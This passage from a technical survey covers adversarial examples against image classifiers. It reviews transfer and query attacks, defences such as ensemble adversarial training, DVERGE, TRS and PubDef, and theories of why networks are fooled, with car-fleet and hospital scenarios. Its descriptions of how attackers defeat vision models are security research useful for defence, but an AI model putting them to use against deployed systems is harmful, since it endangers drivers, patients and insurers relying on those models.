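2. An attacker without the weights must prepare the adversarial example on a surrogate.
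3. The defence prevents examples made on surrogates from fooling the target.
4. Therefore the attacker fails.

The survey limited its claim to attackers who need transfer, which makes it true almost by definition. Extending the claim to everyone who lacks the weights requires the premise that such attackers must rely on transfer. That premise is false, because an attacker can also send altered pictures to the target and learn from its answers. The argument's other premises are doubtful too, since somebody may steal the weights or extract them from a device they bought, and an attacker who can query the target can train a surrogate that closely resembles it.

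If every vehicle in a fleet or every hospital in a group runs the same model, each copy is a perfect surrogate for the others, so a perturbation that fools one copy will fool the rest if it reaches them intact.

### Keeping the model and its data secret

The deepfake experiments show roughly how much secrecy helps. When Mamede and colleagues let the attacker pick the best perturbation from any network except the target, an average of 96.37% of pictures fooled the target. This dropped to the 64.48% reported earlier when they ruled out the closest surrogates, as secrecy about the architecture and training images might. The rate fell from 91.90% to 29.71% for AutoAttack but only from 90.01% to 62.59% for CW-EOT, so a defender who tested only AutoAttack would overestimate the benefit of secrecy.

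It is also hard to keep a model secret once it ships to users. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) warn in *PubDef* that attackers can reverse-engineer such models, and cite a study of Google's filter for phishing pages. A car carries its network on board, so a fleet operator should expect a determined attacker to obtain a copy. A hospital group that keeps its model on a central server has a better chance of protecting the weights.

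### Training on attacks made against other models

Early adversarial training left networks vulnerable to transferred attacks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that networks trained on their own one-step attacks learnt to weaken those attacks instead of resisting strong ones. An adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of images when the attack used its own gradient, but 36.3% when the attack came from an undefended network. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient information that attacks use.

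To fix this, they took some of the training attacks from other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network in training cannot weaken those attacks, so it has to learn to classify the altered images. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/256. Accuracy under attack is for the most damaging attack transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network and training | Unaltered | Under attack |
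|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 78.0% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial | 76.4% | 66.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 55.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarial | 80.2% | 65.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial | 79.8% | 73.0% |

The larger network also ranked first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition. But the method gave little protection against white-box attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that such an attack can still get past it by taking a small random step before using the gradient.

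The protection against transfer is also conditional. Tramèr and colleagues' bound on the error under future transferred attacks holds only if those attacks are, on average, not much stronger than the ones used in training. In their tests, one-step attacks transferred best and iterative ones transferred poorly. Newer iterative methods transfer far better, as the February 2026 benchmark showed, so the 73.0% measures resistance to 2017 attacks. A fleet operator using this defence would have to keep retraining its models as attacks improve.

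### Cleaning up the input first

Preprocessing alters each picture before it reaches the network, to try to remove or disrupt the perturbation. The winner of the 2017 competition used a program that removes adversarial noise. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% over all the submitted attacks but fell to 11.8% against some of them. Another team randomly perturbed each picture before passing it to the network of Tramèr's group, and its accuracy was at least 53.6% against every attack. That was still a large drop, because the network scored 97.9% on the competition's deliberately easy pictures without an attack.

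Attackers responded by including such changes in their calculations. Gu and colleagues describe attacks that randomly resize and pad the picture at each step, or look for one perturbation that works on many shifted or rescaled copies. In another method, a second network learns which transformations best undo the perturbation, while the attacker adjusts the perturbation to withstand them. CW-EOT also allows for changes to the picture, which may be one reason it kept most of its success when Mamede's group excluded the closest surrogates.

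Unusual preprocessing can still obstruct an attacker who doesn't know about it, as the experiment with mismatched face-cropping software showed. In a fleet, however, every car processes its pictures the same way, and an attacker can study the process on a single car. A hospital group that standardises its imaging software has the same problem if an attacker works at one of its clinics.

### Why three voters may protect little

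Another approach is to use several networks and let the majority decide. This works well only if the networks fail on different pictures. Suppose three networks judge 1,000 X-rays as healthy or diseased, and a transferred attack fools each of them on 100. The majority is wrong when the attack fools at least two, so

majority errors = (sum of the overlaps between pairs) − 2 × (images that fool all three)

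The subtraction is needed because an image that fools all three networks appears in three pairs but causes only one wrong verdict. If the failures are independent, 10 images fool both networks in each pair and one image fools all three. The majority then makes 3 × 10 − 2 × 1 = 28 errors, compared with 100 for a single network. If instead 70 images fool both networks in each pair and 60 fool all three, the majority makes 3 × 70 − 2 × 60 = 90 errors, so running three networks spares the hospital only a tenth of the mistakes.

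The same overlap weakens second-reader software, which checks the first program's answer and alerts a doctor when the two disagree. If the two programs failed independently, the second would catch 90 of the 100 images that fool the first, but with the larger overlap it catches only 30. Testing both programs on unaltered images may not reveal the problem, because networks that make different mistakes on those images can still be vulnerable to the same attacks. A large overlap is likely if both suppliers started from the same pre-trained network.

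Three cameras in a car that feed copies of one network will almost always fail together on the same altered sign. A camera and a lidar are less likely to fail together, since paint on a sign does not move the points that a lidar measures. But the attacks on sensor fusion described earlier target both sensors at once, so different hardware does not guarantee independent failures.

### Making the members fail differently

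*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tries to reduce the overlap in the non-robust features that different networks use. It slightly changes a picture of, say, a ship until a hidden layer of one network responds as it would to a picture of a cat. People still see a ship, but the picture now contains non-robust features that this network associates with cats. The other networks then learn to label the picture a ship. Each network takes a turn as the source of the altered pictures, so all of them learn to ignore the patterns that fool the others, though they may keep fragile patterns of their own.

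They tested groups of three small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled another. With ADP, an older method that makes the networks' less likely answers differ, 60% to 70% transferred. With GAL, which makes their gradients differ, over 80% transferred between two of the three networks. With a 5% overlap, the X-ray example would have at most 15 majority errors.

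These results are for attacks on one network in the group. An attacker who has all the networks can attack their combined answer instead. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to white-box attacks remains quite low, because their method spreads the weaknesses among the networks without removing them.

GAL's poor result seems to contradict the earlier explanation that attacks transfer when gradients align. But a gradient describes the loss only close to the starting picture, and two networks can have perpendicular gradients there and still have decision boundaries close together. *TRS* (2021) gives an upper limit on the probability that a targeted attack transfers between two networks:

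P(transfer) ≤ (L₁ + L₂) / [ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²]

Here L₁ and L₂ are the networks' average losses on unaltered pictures, and ℓ is the lowest loss either network has for the attacker's chosen label before the attack. B is the greatest length of either network's gradient, S is the greatest cosine between the two gradients, and β limits how fast a gradient can change as the picture changes. The formula applies only when the denominator is positive.

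Making the gradients perpendicular (S = 0) instead of parallel (S = 1) reduces the expression in round brackets only from 2 to about 1.71, whereas halving their length halves the whole middle term. The training method in *TRS* therefore penalises both similar gradients and long ones, including long gradients at nearby pictures.

The experiments agree with the theory. Under projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, ensembles trained only to have different gradients had 0% accuracy, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE and 50.5% for full TRS. At a budget of 0.02, about 5/255, accuracy fell to 10.5% for DVERGE and 15.1% for TRS. These were white-box attacks on the whole ensemble, and both budgets were below the usual 8/255. A hospital group that can keep its models secret might benefit from such an ensemble, but a fleet in which every car carries all its networks should not rely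 on it.

### Training against public models

Sitawarin's group narrowed the problem to attackers who are both likely and hard to stop by other means. The attacker they consider downloads a public model and runs a known attack on it. This attacker can't train a network and can submit only a few pictures to the target, too few to learn from its answers.

The defender can then list the attacker's options in advance, as in a game. With four public models and one attack, the attacker has four choices. If the defender trains a separate network against each and picks among them at random with the best possible odds, accuracy under attack averages 73.0%. A single network trained against all four is at least 90.4% accurate against each.

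PubDef builds on this second strategy. It uses three or four public models that differ mainly in training method, such as ordinary training or training to withstand poor image quality. The defender computes the attacks once, before training, so the method takes less computation than adversarial training. The test used 264 attacks from 24 public models and 11 algorithms, and nearly all of these attacks were absent from training. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under the most successful attack. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

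| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0% | 81.5% / 0% | 80.4% / 0% |
| One adversarially trained network | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% / 59.6% | 6.3% / 2.1% | not tested |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

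PubDef is clearly the best of these against the attacker it assumes, and it costs very little clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, neither ensemble beat a single adversarially trained network. (DVERGE's collapse on CIFAR-100 probably says little about the idea, since its inventors designed it for CIFAR-10 and it is difficult to train on other data.)

However, the result depends heavily on assumptions about the attacker. A white-box attack reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, and Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could probably defeat it with a privately trained surrogate. A dishonest clinic may already have thousands of suitable images, and it could use the insurer's decisions on its past claims as labels. The defence is therefore better suited to protecting a hospital group from outsiders with free software than from its own members.

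### Attackers who ask the target

Query attacks show the gap in the original argument most directly. Sitawarin and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network with the Square attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the right answer. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 55.2% after 100 queries per picture and to 8.8% after 1,000. An adversarially trained network, which resisted transfer less well, still scored 67.3% after 1,000 queries.

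Adding random noise to each input made the answers less informative and raised PubDef's accuracy after 1,000 queries to 79.8%, though its clean accuracy fell to 88.9%. An attacker could remove some of the noise by submitting each picture several times and averaging the answers, but this would take more queries. Operators can also limit queries, look for suspicious patterns, and return labels without confidence scores.

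Returning only labels isn't enough to stop these attacks. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, March 2026) presents an attack that needs only labels and comes with a mathematical guarantee. It trains a small surrogate to copy the target's answers on 300 pictures, including the one under attack, and then makes an adversarial example for the surrogate. If the example fails against the target, the attack adds it to the surrogate's training data with the target's label, then searches a smaller region around it.

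The guarantee follows from this shrinking. Successive examples eventually lie so close together that the surrogate must give both the same label. But the surrogate has already learnt the target's label for the earlier one. If the surrogate now gives a wrong label to the new example, the target must have given that wrong label to the earlier one, so the attack had already succeeded. If the search region shrinks by a factor t each round, this happens within about

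ln(δγ/m) / ln(1/t)

rounds, where δ is the initial search radius, γ limits how quickly the surrogate's output can change, and m is the smallest confidence margin it must keep on its training pictures. With the published settings of δ = 0.125 and t = 0.99, and illustrative values of γ = 10 and m = 0.1, the limit is about 251 rounds.

The proof assumes that the surrogate has an adversarial example in the search region in every round. This assumption fails if the target has none in that region, because an accurate surrogate will eventually have none there either. The theorem therefore does not show that every black-box model is vulnerable. Chistyakova and Pautov say the assumption can be checked in practice, but they hope to weaken it in future work.

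In tests, the attack succeeded on all 100 ImageNet pictures for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, neither of which had a special defence. It used about 490 queries per picture. However, the largest change to any colour value averaged 0.153 for the convolutional network and 0.165 for the transformer, roughly five times the usual budget of 8/255. The other label-only attacks tested on the convolutional network needed even larger changes by this measure.

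Needing 490 queries does not protect a fleet, because the owner of one car can test its network without the manufacturer noticing. A hospital group can count queries to its server and would probably notice hundreds of nearly identical scans. It loses that advantage if its supplier sells the same model to anyone who wants to test it.

### Estimating the risk that remains

A defender who can't stop transfer may still want to know how likely it is. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (November 2025) argue that testing every possible surrogate is infeasible and propose testing a small, varied selection. They choose the surrogates by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks respond internally to the same inputs. The selection must have more than two surrogates, including at least one very similar to the target and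 at least one very different. They then use regression to estimate the risk from the test results.

Cox and Bunzel suggest a score of about 0.55 or more for "similar" and 0.35 or less for "different". Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another, so few standard networks would meet either threshold. Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, so the accuracy of the estimates is still unknown.

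The September 2026 deepfake results give reason to doubt that a single similarity score can work, because the importance of different traits changes with the attack. How to combine the results from different surrogates also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An insurer that allows one submission per claim could reasonably average over plausible surrogates, but a hospital group whose server accepts repeated submissions should count a picture as vulnerable if any surrogate produces an attack that works. For a fleet, one surrogate should be an exact copy of the network in the cars, since anyone who buys a car may be able to extract the network from it.

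## Explanations of adversarial examples from data, linearity and geometry

None of the defences against transfer removes the weakness that attackers exploit, and engineers can hardly remove it without knowing where it comes from. Yuan and colleagues called the cause an open question in 2017. A good explanation has to account for at least four facts:

- The changes are tiny, and their direction matters more than their size. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, cut the accuracy of digit classifiers to zero with changes averaging about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%.
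- The wrong answers are confident. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a digit network in 2014, its average confidence in its answers was 97.6%.
- The same change often fools other networks, which tend to agree on the wrong label.
- People looking at the same altered pictures still give the right answer.

### Rare pockets in the space of images

Szegedy's group suggested that a network is right almost everywhere but wrong in countless tiny pockets. Test images almost never fall in one, but the pockets are spread so densely that every image has one nearby. The group compared them to the rational numbers, which are fractions of whole numbers. A program that sorted numbers into positive and negative but got every fraction wrong would pass any random test, because a number drawn at random from a continuous range is practically never a fraction. Yet every number has fractions arbitrarily close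 to it.

This explains why tiny adversarial changes fool the network and random ones don't, but *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out that it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. If the training data miss the pockets, the remedy is adversarial training. Szegedy's group tried an early form of it on a small digit network and brought its error rate below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best standard method. Those error rates are for unaltered digits, and the group did not report whether the network had become harder to attack.

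Goodfellow and colleagues found strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. They changed an image of a digit step by step in the direction of an attack, and the network gave wrong answers over a long unbroken stretch. They also attacked the combined answer of twelve networks trained from different random starting points. Accidental pockets should rarely coincide across networks, so averaging should have removed most of them, but the error rate was still 91.1%.

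### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and decides by whether the score is positive. If an attacker may change each of n values by at most ε, the score changes by

w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ ≤ ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

The fast gradient sign method reaches this limit. If the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs n even though no single input changes by more than ε.

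The table gives the change in score for ε = 8/255 when every weight has size 0.01. The random changes are the same size as the attacker's, but the sign of each one is random.

| Input | Values | Attack | Random changes, typically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| Colour photograph, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 47 | 0.12 |

Engineers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, although the networks as a whole are not linear. The linearity theory explains why random noise fails to fool them. It also explains their high confidence in wrong answers, since the score for the wrong class keeps rising as the attacker moves further in the same direction. Adversarial examples would transfer between networks if networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, which would align their gradients.

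Goodfellow and colleagues tested this last point by running adversarial examples made for a deep network through a linear model and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to stored patterns. When the deep network and the simpler model both misclassified an example, the linear model predicted the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Linear behaviour therefore seems to account for much, but not all, of the agreement.

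The linearity explanation implies that a less linear model would help. The RBF network still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, RBF networks do not generalise well, and the deeper versions Goodfellow's group tried were hard to train.

Tanay and Griffin objected that the score before the attack also grows with the number of inputs. Suppose each value in the example above contributes 0.0005 on average towards the right answer. The digit then scores 0.39 and the photograph 75. The attack removes 63% of the score in both cases, so neither answer changes.

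They checked this by enlarging handwritten threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. At both sizes, a linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling it on 99% of the digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel. The test somewhat favors their argument because they interpolated the new pixels from the old ones, so each pixel carried about as much evidence as before. If the extra pixels added mostly irrelevant detail, the attack's effect would grow faster than the classifier's score. Still, a large number of inputs is clearly not enough by itself to make a model fragile.

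Linearity isn't enough to produce adversarial examples either. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier to distinguish two kinds of images, whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black or all white. The classifier learnt to ignore the left half. Changing its output required turning the right half from black to white or back, which also changes the correct label, so it had no adversarial examples.

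### A boundary that leans towards the data

In Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, real pictures occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. Training constrains where the decision boundary cuts the sheet but not the angle of the cut. If the boundary tilts until it lies almost flat against the sheet, every picture is close to the boundary.

Suppose each picture is described by two measurements, x₁ and x₂. In real pictures, x₁ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and x₂ is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ and one that uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ agree on all real pictures. But a picture at (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from the first classifier's boundary and only about 0.1 from the second's. An attacker can therefore fool the second classifier with a change about a tenth as large, made mostly to x₂, which never varies in real pictures.

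The argument also holds if the pictures vary slightly in that direction. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance there is a millionth of the variance in the useful direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the label of only 0.2% of pictures, so it would barely affect clean accuracy.

They blame the tilt on overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data. When they replaced 5% of the black-and-white pictures with pure noise, a classifier forced to fit every training picture found a direction along which the pictures barely varied but which happened to separate the noisy ones. The changes that fooled this classifier were then hard to see and looked like the random speckle that fools deep networks. The remedy is regularisation, which discourages such fits by penalising large weights. On threes and sevens, strong regularisation kept the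 boundary within about 4 degrees of the line midway between the average three and the average seven, while weak regularisation let it tilt by 83 degrees.

It is less clear how to apply this remedy to a deep network. The penalty worked only when the classifier's inputs were raw pixel values. After a common preprocessing step that rescales all directions to equal variance, a regularised classifier had an error rate of 1.5%, but a change of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. Tanay and Griffin said in 2016 that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible.

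Transfer is harder to explain this way, because accidents in one half of a dataset should not recur in the other. Szegedy's group trained digit networks on two separate halves of a dataset. Attacks made on one network caused 5.9% errors on the other, and 43% when enlarged to an average of 0.1 per pixel. Random noise of that size caused 2.7%. The two networks' boundaries could still lean in similar directions for different accidental reasons, because the directions in which digits hardly vary are the same in both halves, but Tanay and Griffin did not test this.

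### Too few examples to learn a robust rule

Overfitting often means that a model has seen too few examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how many more examples a robust classifier needs than a standard one in a simple case. Each class is a Gaussian cloud of points with d coordinates. One cloud is centred on a vector θ of length √d, and the other on −θ. The noise in each coordinate is about d^¼ times a small constant, so a single coordinate is weak evidence of a point's class, but all the coordinates together are enough to identify it.

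With the constants left out, the number of labelled examples needed is as follows:

- for ordinary accuracy of 99%, a single example;
- for 99% robust accuracy against changes of up to ε per coordinate, no more than about ε²√d;
- for robust accuracy noticeably better than a coin toss, at least about ε²√d / log d, whatever the learning method.

The last two apply when ε is a fixed fraction of at most ¼. For changes below about d^(−¼)/4, one example is enough even for robustness.

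The √d follows from the formula for linear models. A linear classifier built from one example can use that example's coordinates as its weights. These weights are mostly noise of size d^¼, so their absolute values add up to about d × d^¼, and an attack moves the score by ε times that sum. A typical score is about d, so the attack succeeds once ε exceeds roughly d^(−¼). Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the attack fails once n exceeds about ε²√d. For a photograph with 150,528 values, √d is 388. Quadrupling the number of values doubles the number of examples needed for the same ε.

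The lower limit holds for every method because the attacker can also average the examples, then subtract the estimated centre from each new point to make the two classes look alike. The same perturbation works against any classifier trained on those examples, so a shortage of data would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between such classifiers.

However, the result depends on the kind of data. If every coordinate is either −1 or 1, a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding each value to the nearer of the two, so a single example is again sufficient. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding step made digit networks much more robust, but it made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

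Schmidt and colleagues also used adversarial training on a CIFAR-10 network. Under attack, it classified essentially all its training pictures correctly but only 47% of new ones, compared with 87% of new pictures without an attack. The network was evidently capable of robust behaviour, but this did not generalise to new pictures. On a larger set of over 600,000 house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving long before robust accuracy did. Both results, from 2018, are what a shortage of data would produce.

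### Whether more images help

If a shortage of training data makes models easy to fool, models trained on more images should be harder to fool. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test images in six ways, including random colour changes, overlaid geometric patterns, pasted-in objects and artistic renderings, and measured how often a correct answer became wrong.

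Models trained on ten times as much data were fooled 3.2 percentage points less often. From the smallest dataset to the largest, this trend lowers the rate from about 36% to 23%. But the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, ten times as much data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in model size. The quality of the data may matter more than the quantity. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and was fooled 10.3% of the time, slightly less often than models trained on about 155 times as many images.

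This result is disappointing for anyone hoping that larger datasets will solve the problem, but it tests the theory only indirectly. The alterations used no gradients and had no perturbation budget, so most were more like natural disturbances such as bad weather than worst-case attacks. Almost all the models had also been trained in the standard way. Zimmerli and colleagues cite other work in which adversarial training benefited substantially from more data, especially good synthetic images, which supports the theory of Schmidt's group more directly. Extra data seems to help mainly when models are also trained for robustness.

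People did better than the models here too. Six volunteers sorted pictures covered with the geometric patterns into ten classes with over 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty. At the hardest level, the best of the five models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Some researchers suspected that no amount of data or better training would be enough, because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied this with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network must classify which sphere the point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that moved points along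 the surface of the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The reason is concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. Almost the whole surface therefore lies in a narrow band around the equator, wherever one places the poles. If a classifier is wrong only in a cap around the north pole, that cap must extend down to about 0.10 above the equator to cover even 1% of the surface. Nearly every other point is then within a short step of the cap.

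A cap is also the best case for the defender. According to an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how far a region's neighbourhood must extend, no other region of the same area is further from the rest of the sphere on average. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations (2.33 for a rate of 1%). With 1% errors, the distance is at most 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. Doubling the 0.10 would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to this limit wherever their error rates were high enough to measure.

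The theorem still allows robust classifiers, even on the spheres. A program that measures the distance from the centre is always right and has no adversarial examples. A simple network designed for the task learnt this rule when given unlimited training data. When trained on a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points, although most of its 500 coefficients were wrong, because their errors cancelled out on typical points. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution, ordinary training moved it away from that solution, and they could find adversarial examples after 1,000 steps. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. The vulnerability on this task therefore comes from how standard networks learn, combined with a geometry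 in which even very rare errors lie close to typical points.

The remedy, then, is to reduce the model's ordinary errors. Gilmer and colleagues also concluded that, on the spheres, nothing distinguishes adversarial examples from other errors, so a detector could not pick them out. Medical images seem different, since simple detectors caught standard attacks on them.

### Do the theorems apply to photographs and people?

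Similar results hold for other shapes. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites one for strings of n random bits, in which an attacker who can flip a number of bits proportional to √n can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. For pictures whose values run from 0 to 1, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a bound that applies to every classifier. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible pictures. A random picture from that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

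1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how tightly the class is concentrated, and equals 1 if its pictures are spread evenly over all possible pixel values. In that case, the probability is 99.97% for ε = 1, which is a very small change to a photograph.

The guarantee depends on U, which is very large for real photographs. Photographs of dogs, for example, are a vanishingly small share of all possible pictures, most of which look like static. If every value in a photograph could vary over only half its range, U would be 2^150,528, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 129. A change of that size is plainly visible, averaging a third of the brightness range per value. In the ℓ∞ norm, the formula guarantees nothing at the usual budget of 8/255 even when U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that the main cause of the vulnerability is the distribution of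 the data, not the number of dimensions.

In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues tried to avoid this difficulty by assuming that a smooth generator turns random numbers into realistic pictures. Their limits on robustness hold for any classifier, including, as they acknowledged, the human visual system. Schmidt and colleagues objected that a theory covering both people and networks cannot explain why the same pictures fool only the networks. A shortage of training data could explain the difference, because a person who has seen enough examples could be robust.

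People may have adversarial examples too, but nobody can find them without computing the gradients of a brain. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) explores what universal bounds on robustness imply for human vision. Even if people do have adversarial examples, that would not explain why they resist the particular changes that defeat networks.

Gilmer and colleagues' own check on handwritten digits suggests that geometry is not the main limit on robustness. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits but lay 6.59 away from a digit on average. A real convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only about 1.3 away. That is about a fifth of the distance in the constructed set, so the geometry of the digits left room for much greater robustness at that error rate.

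Mathematicians are still extending these theorems, for example to random convolutional networks in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025). However, the theorems have become less accepted as an account of real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and says it probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

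### Model size and smoothness

Other results concern how steeply a network's output can change. A network's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. A small enough L rules out adversarial examples within a given budget, but a large L doesn't prove that they exist. Szegedy's group calculated upper limits on L for each of the eight main layers of AlexNet, a leading image network of 2012. The product of these limits, ignoring the normalisation steps between layers, allows a magnification of about 790,000.

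Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that small models have to be steep if they fit noisy training data closely. For n examples with d values each and a model with p adjustable parameters,

L ≥ c × √(nd / p)

where c is a constant, apart from logarithmic factors. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d. The standard ImageNet training set has 1.2 million images, so at 150,528 values each, n × d is about 180 billion. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters, which makes the square root about 84. Photographs vary in far fewer than 150,528 independent ways, so the real requirement is probably much lower.

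*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, concludes from work of this kind that robust training needs both a lot of data and a lot of parameters. The larger benefit of model size in the 2025 comparison of 36 models is consistent with this, although Zimmerli and colleagues did not measure how steep the models were. The theorem also assumes data that concentrate much as points on a sphere do, so the doubts about photographs apply to it too. It gives only a minimum, and a network with enough parameters to be smooth may still be steep, because ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training pictures and does not penalise steepness between them.

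## Explanations of adversarial examples from the features networks learn

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks respond to real patterns in photographs that people cannot see. Training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it will use any pattern that helps. A faint texture is as useful as a tail or a pair of ears if it predicts the label equally well. Most older theories instead treat an adversarial example as a mistake caused by scarce data, a tilted boundary or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

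### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take a task with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change the attacker may make:

useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

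robustly useful: E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose f is a weighted sum of pixel values with a usefulness of 0.3. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can lower y · f by 8/255 times the sum of the absolute weights. If that sum is 5, the average of y · f falls to 0.14 and the feature is robust. If it is 20, the average falls to −0.33, and the feature indicates the wrong class on average.

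Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the budget and the norm, which people choose to match their own eyesight. This is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) points out that the definition has a loophole, because adding a useless but fragile pattern to a robust feature can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but argue that such mixtures could not have produced their experimental results.

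### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Their main experiment has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on a set of labelled photographs.
2. Pick a target class for each training picture, and perturb the picture slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered picture with the target class. A person now sees, for example, a dog labelled "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on nothing but these altered pictures and their new labels.
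5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version they picked the targets at random, and in another they used a fixed rule that maps each class to one other class. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test pictures. Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
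| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With random targets, a picture of a dog may carry any label, so what a person sees in it hardly helps to predict the label, but the perturbation does. If perturbations were quirks of the first network, the second would have learnt to recognise those quirks, which ordinary photographs do not contain, and would have scored about 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored 63.3%, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class.

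The fixed rule is a harder test because it gives every dog the same wrong label. The visible content therefore predicts the training labels perfectly, and a network that relied on it would get every test picture wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it had evidently learnt the non-robust features even though an easier cue was available.

The experiment also supports the idea that attacks transfer between models because the models rely on the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learnt from these pictures, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that architecture.

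### Counter-examples and replies

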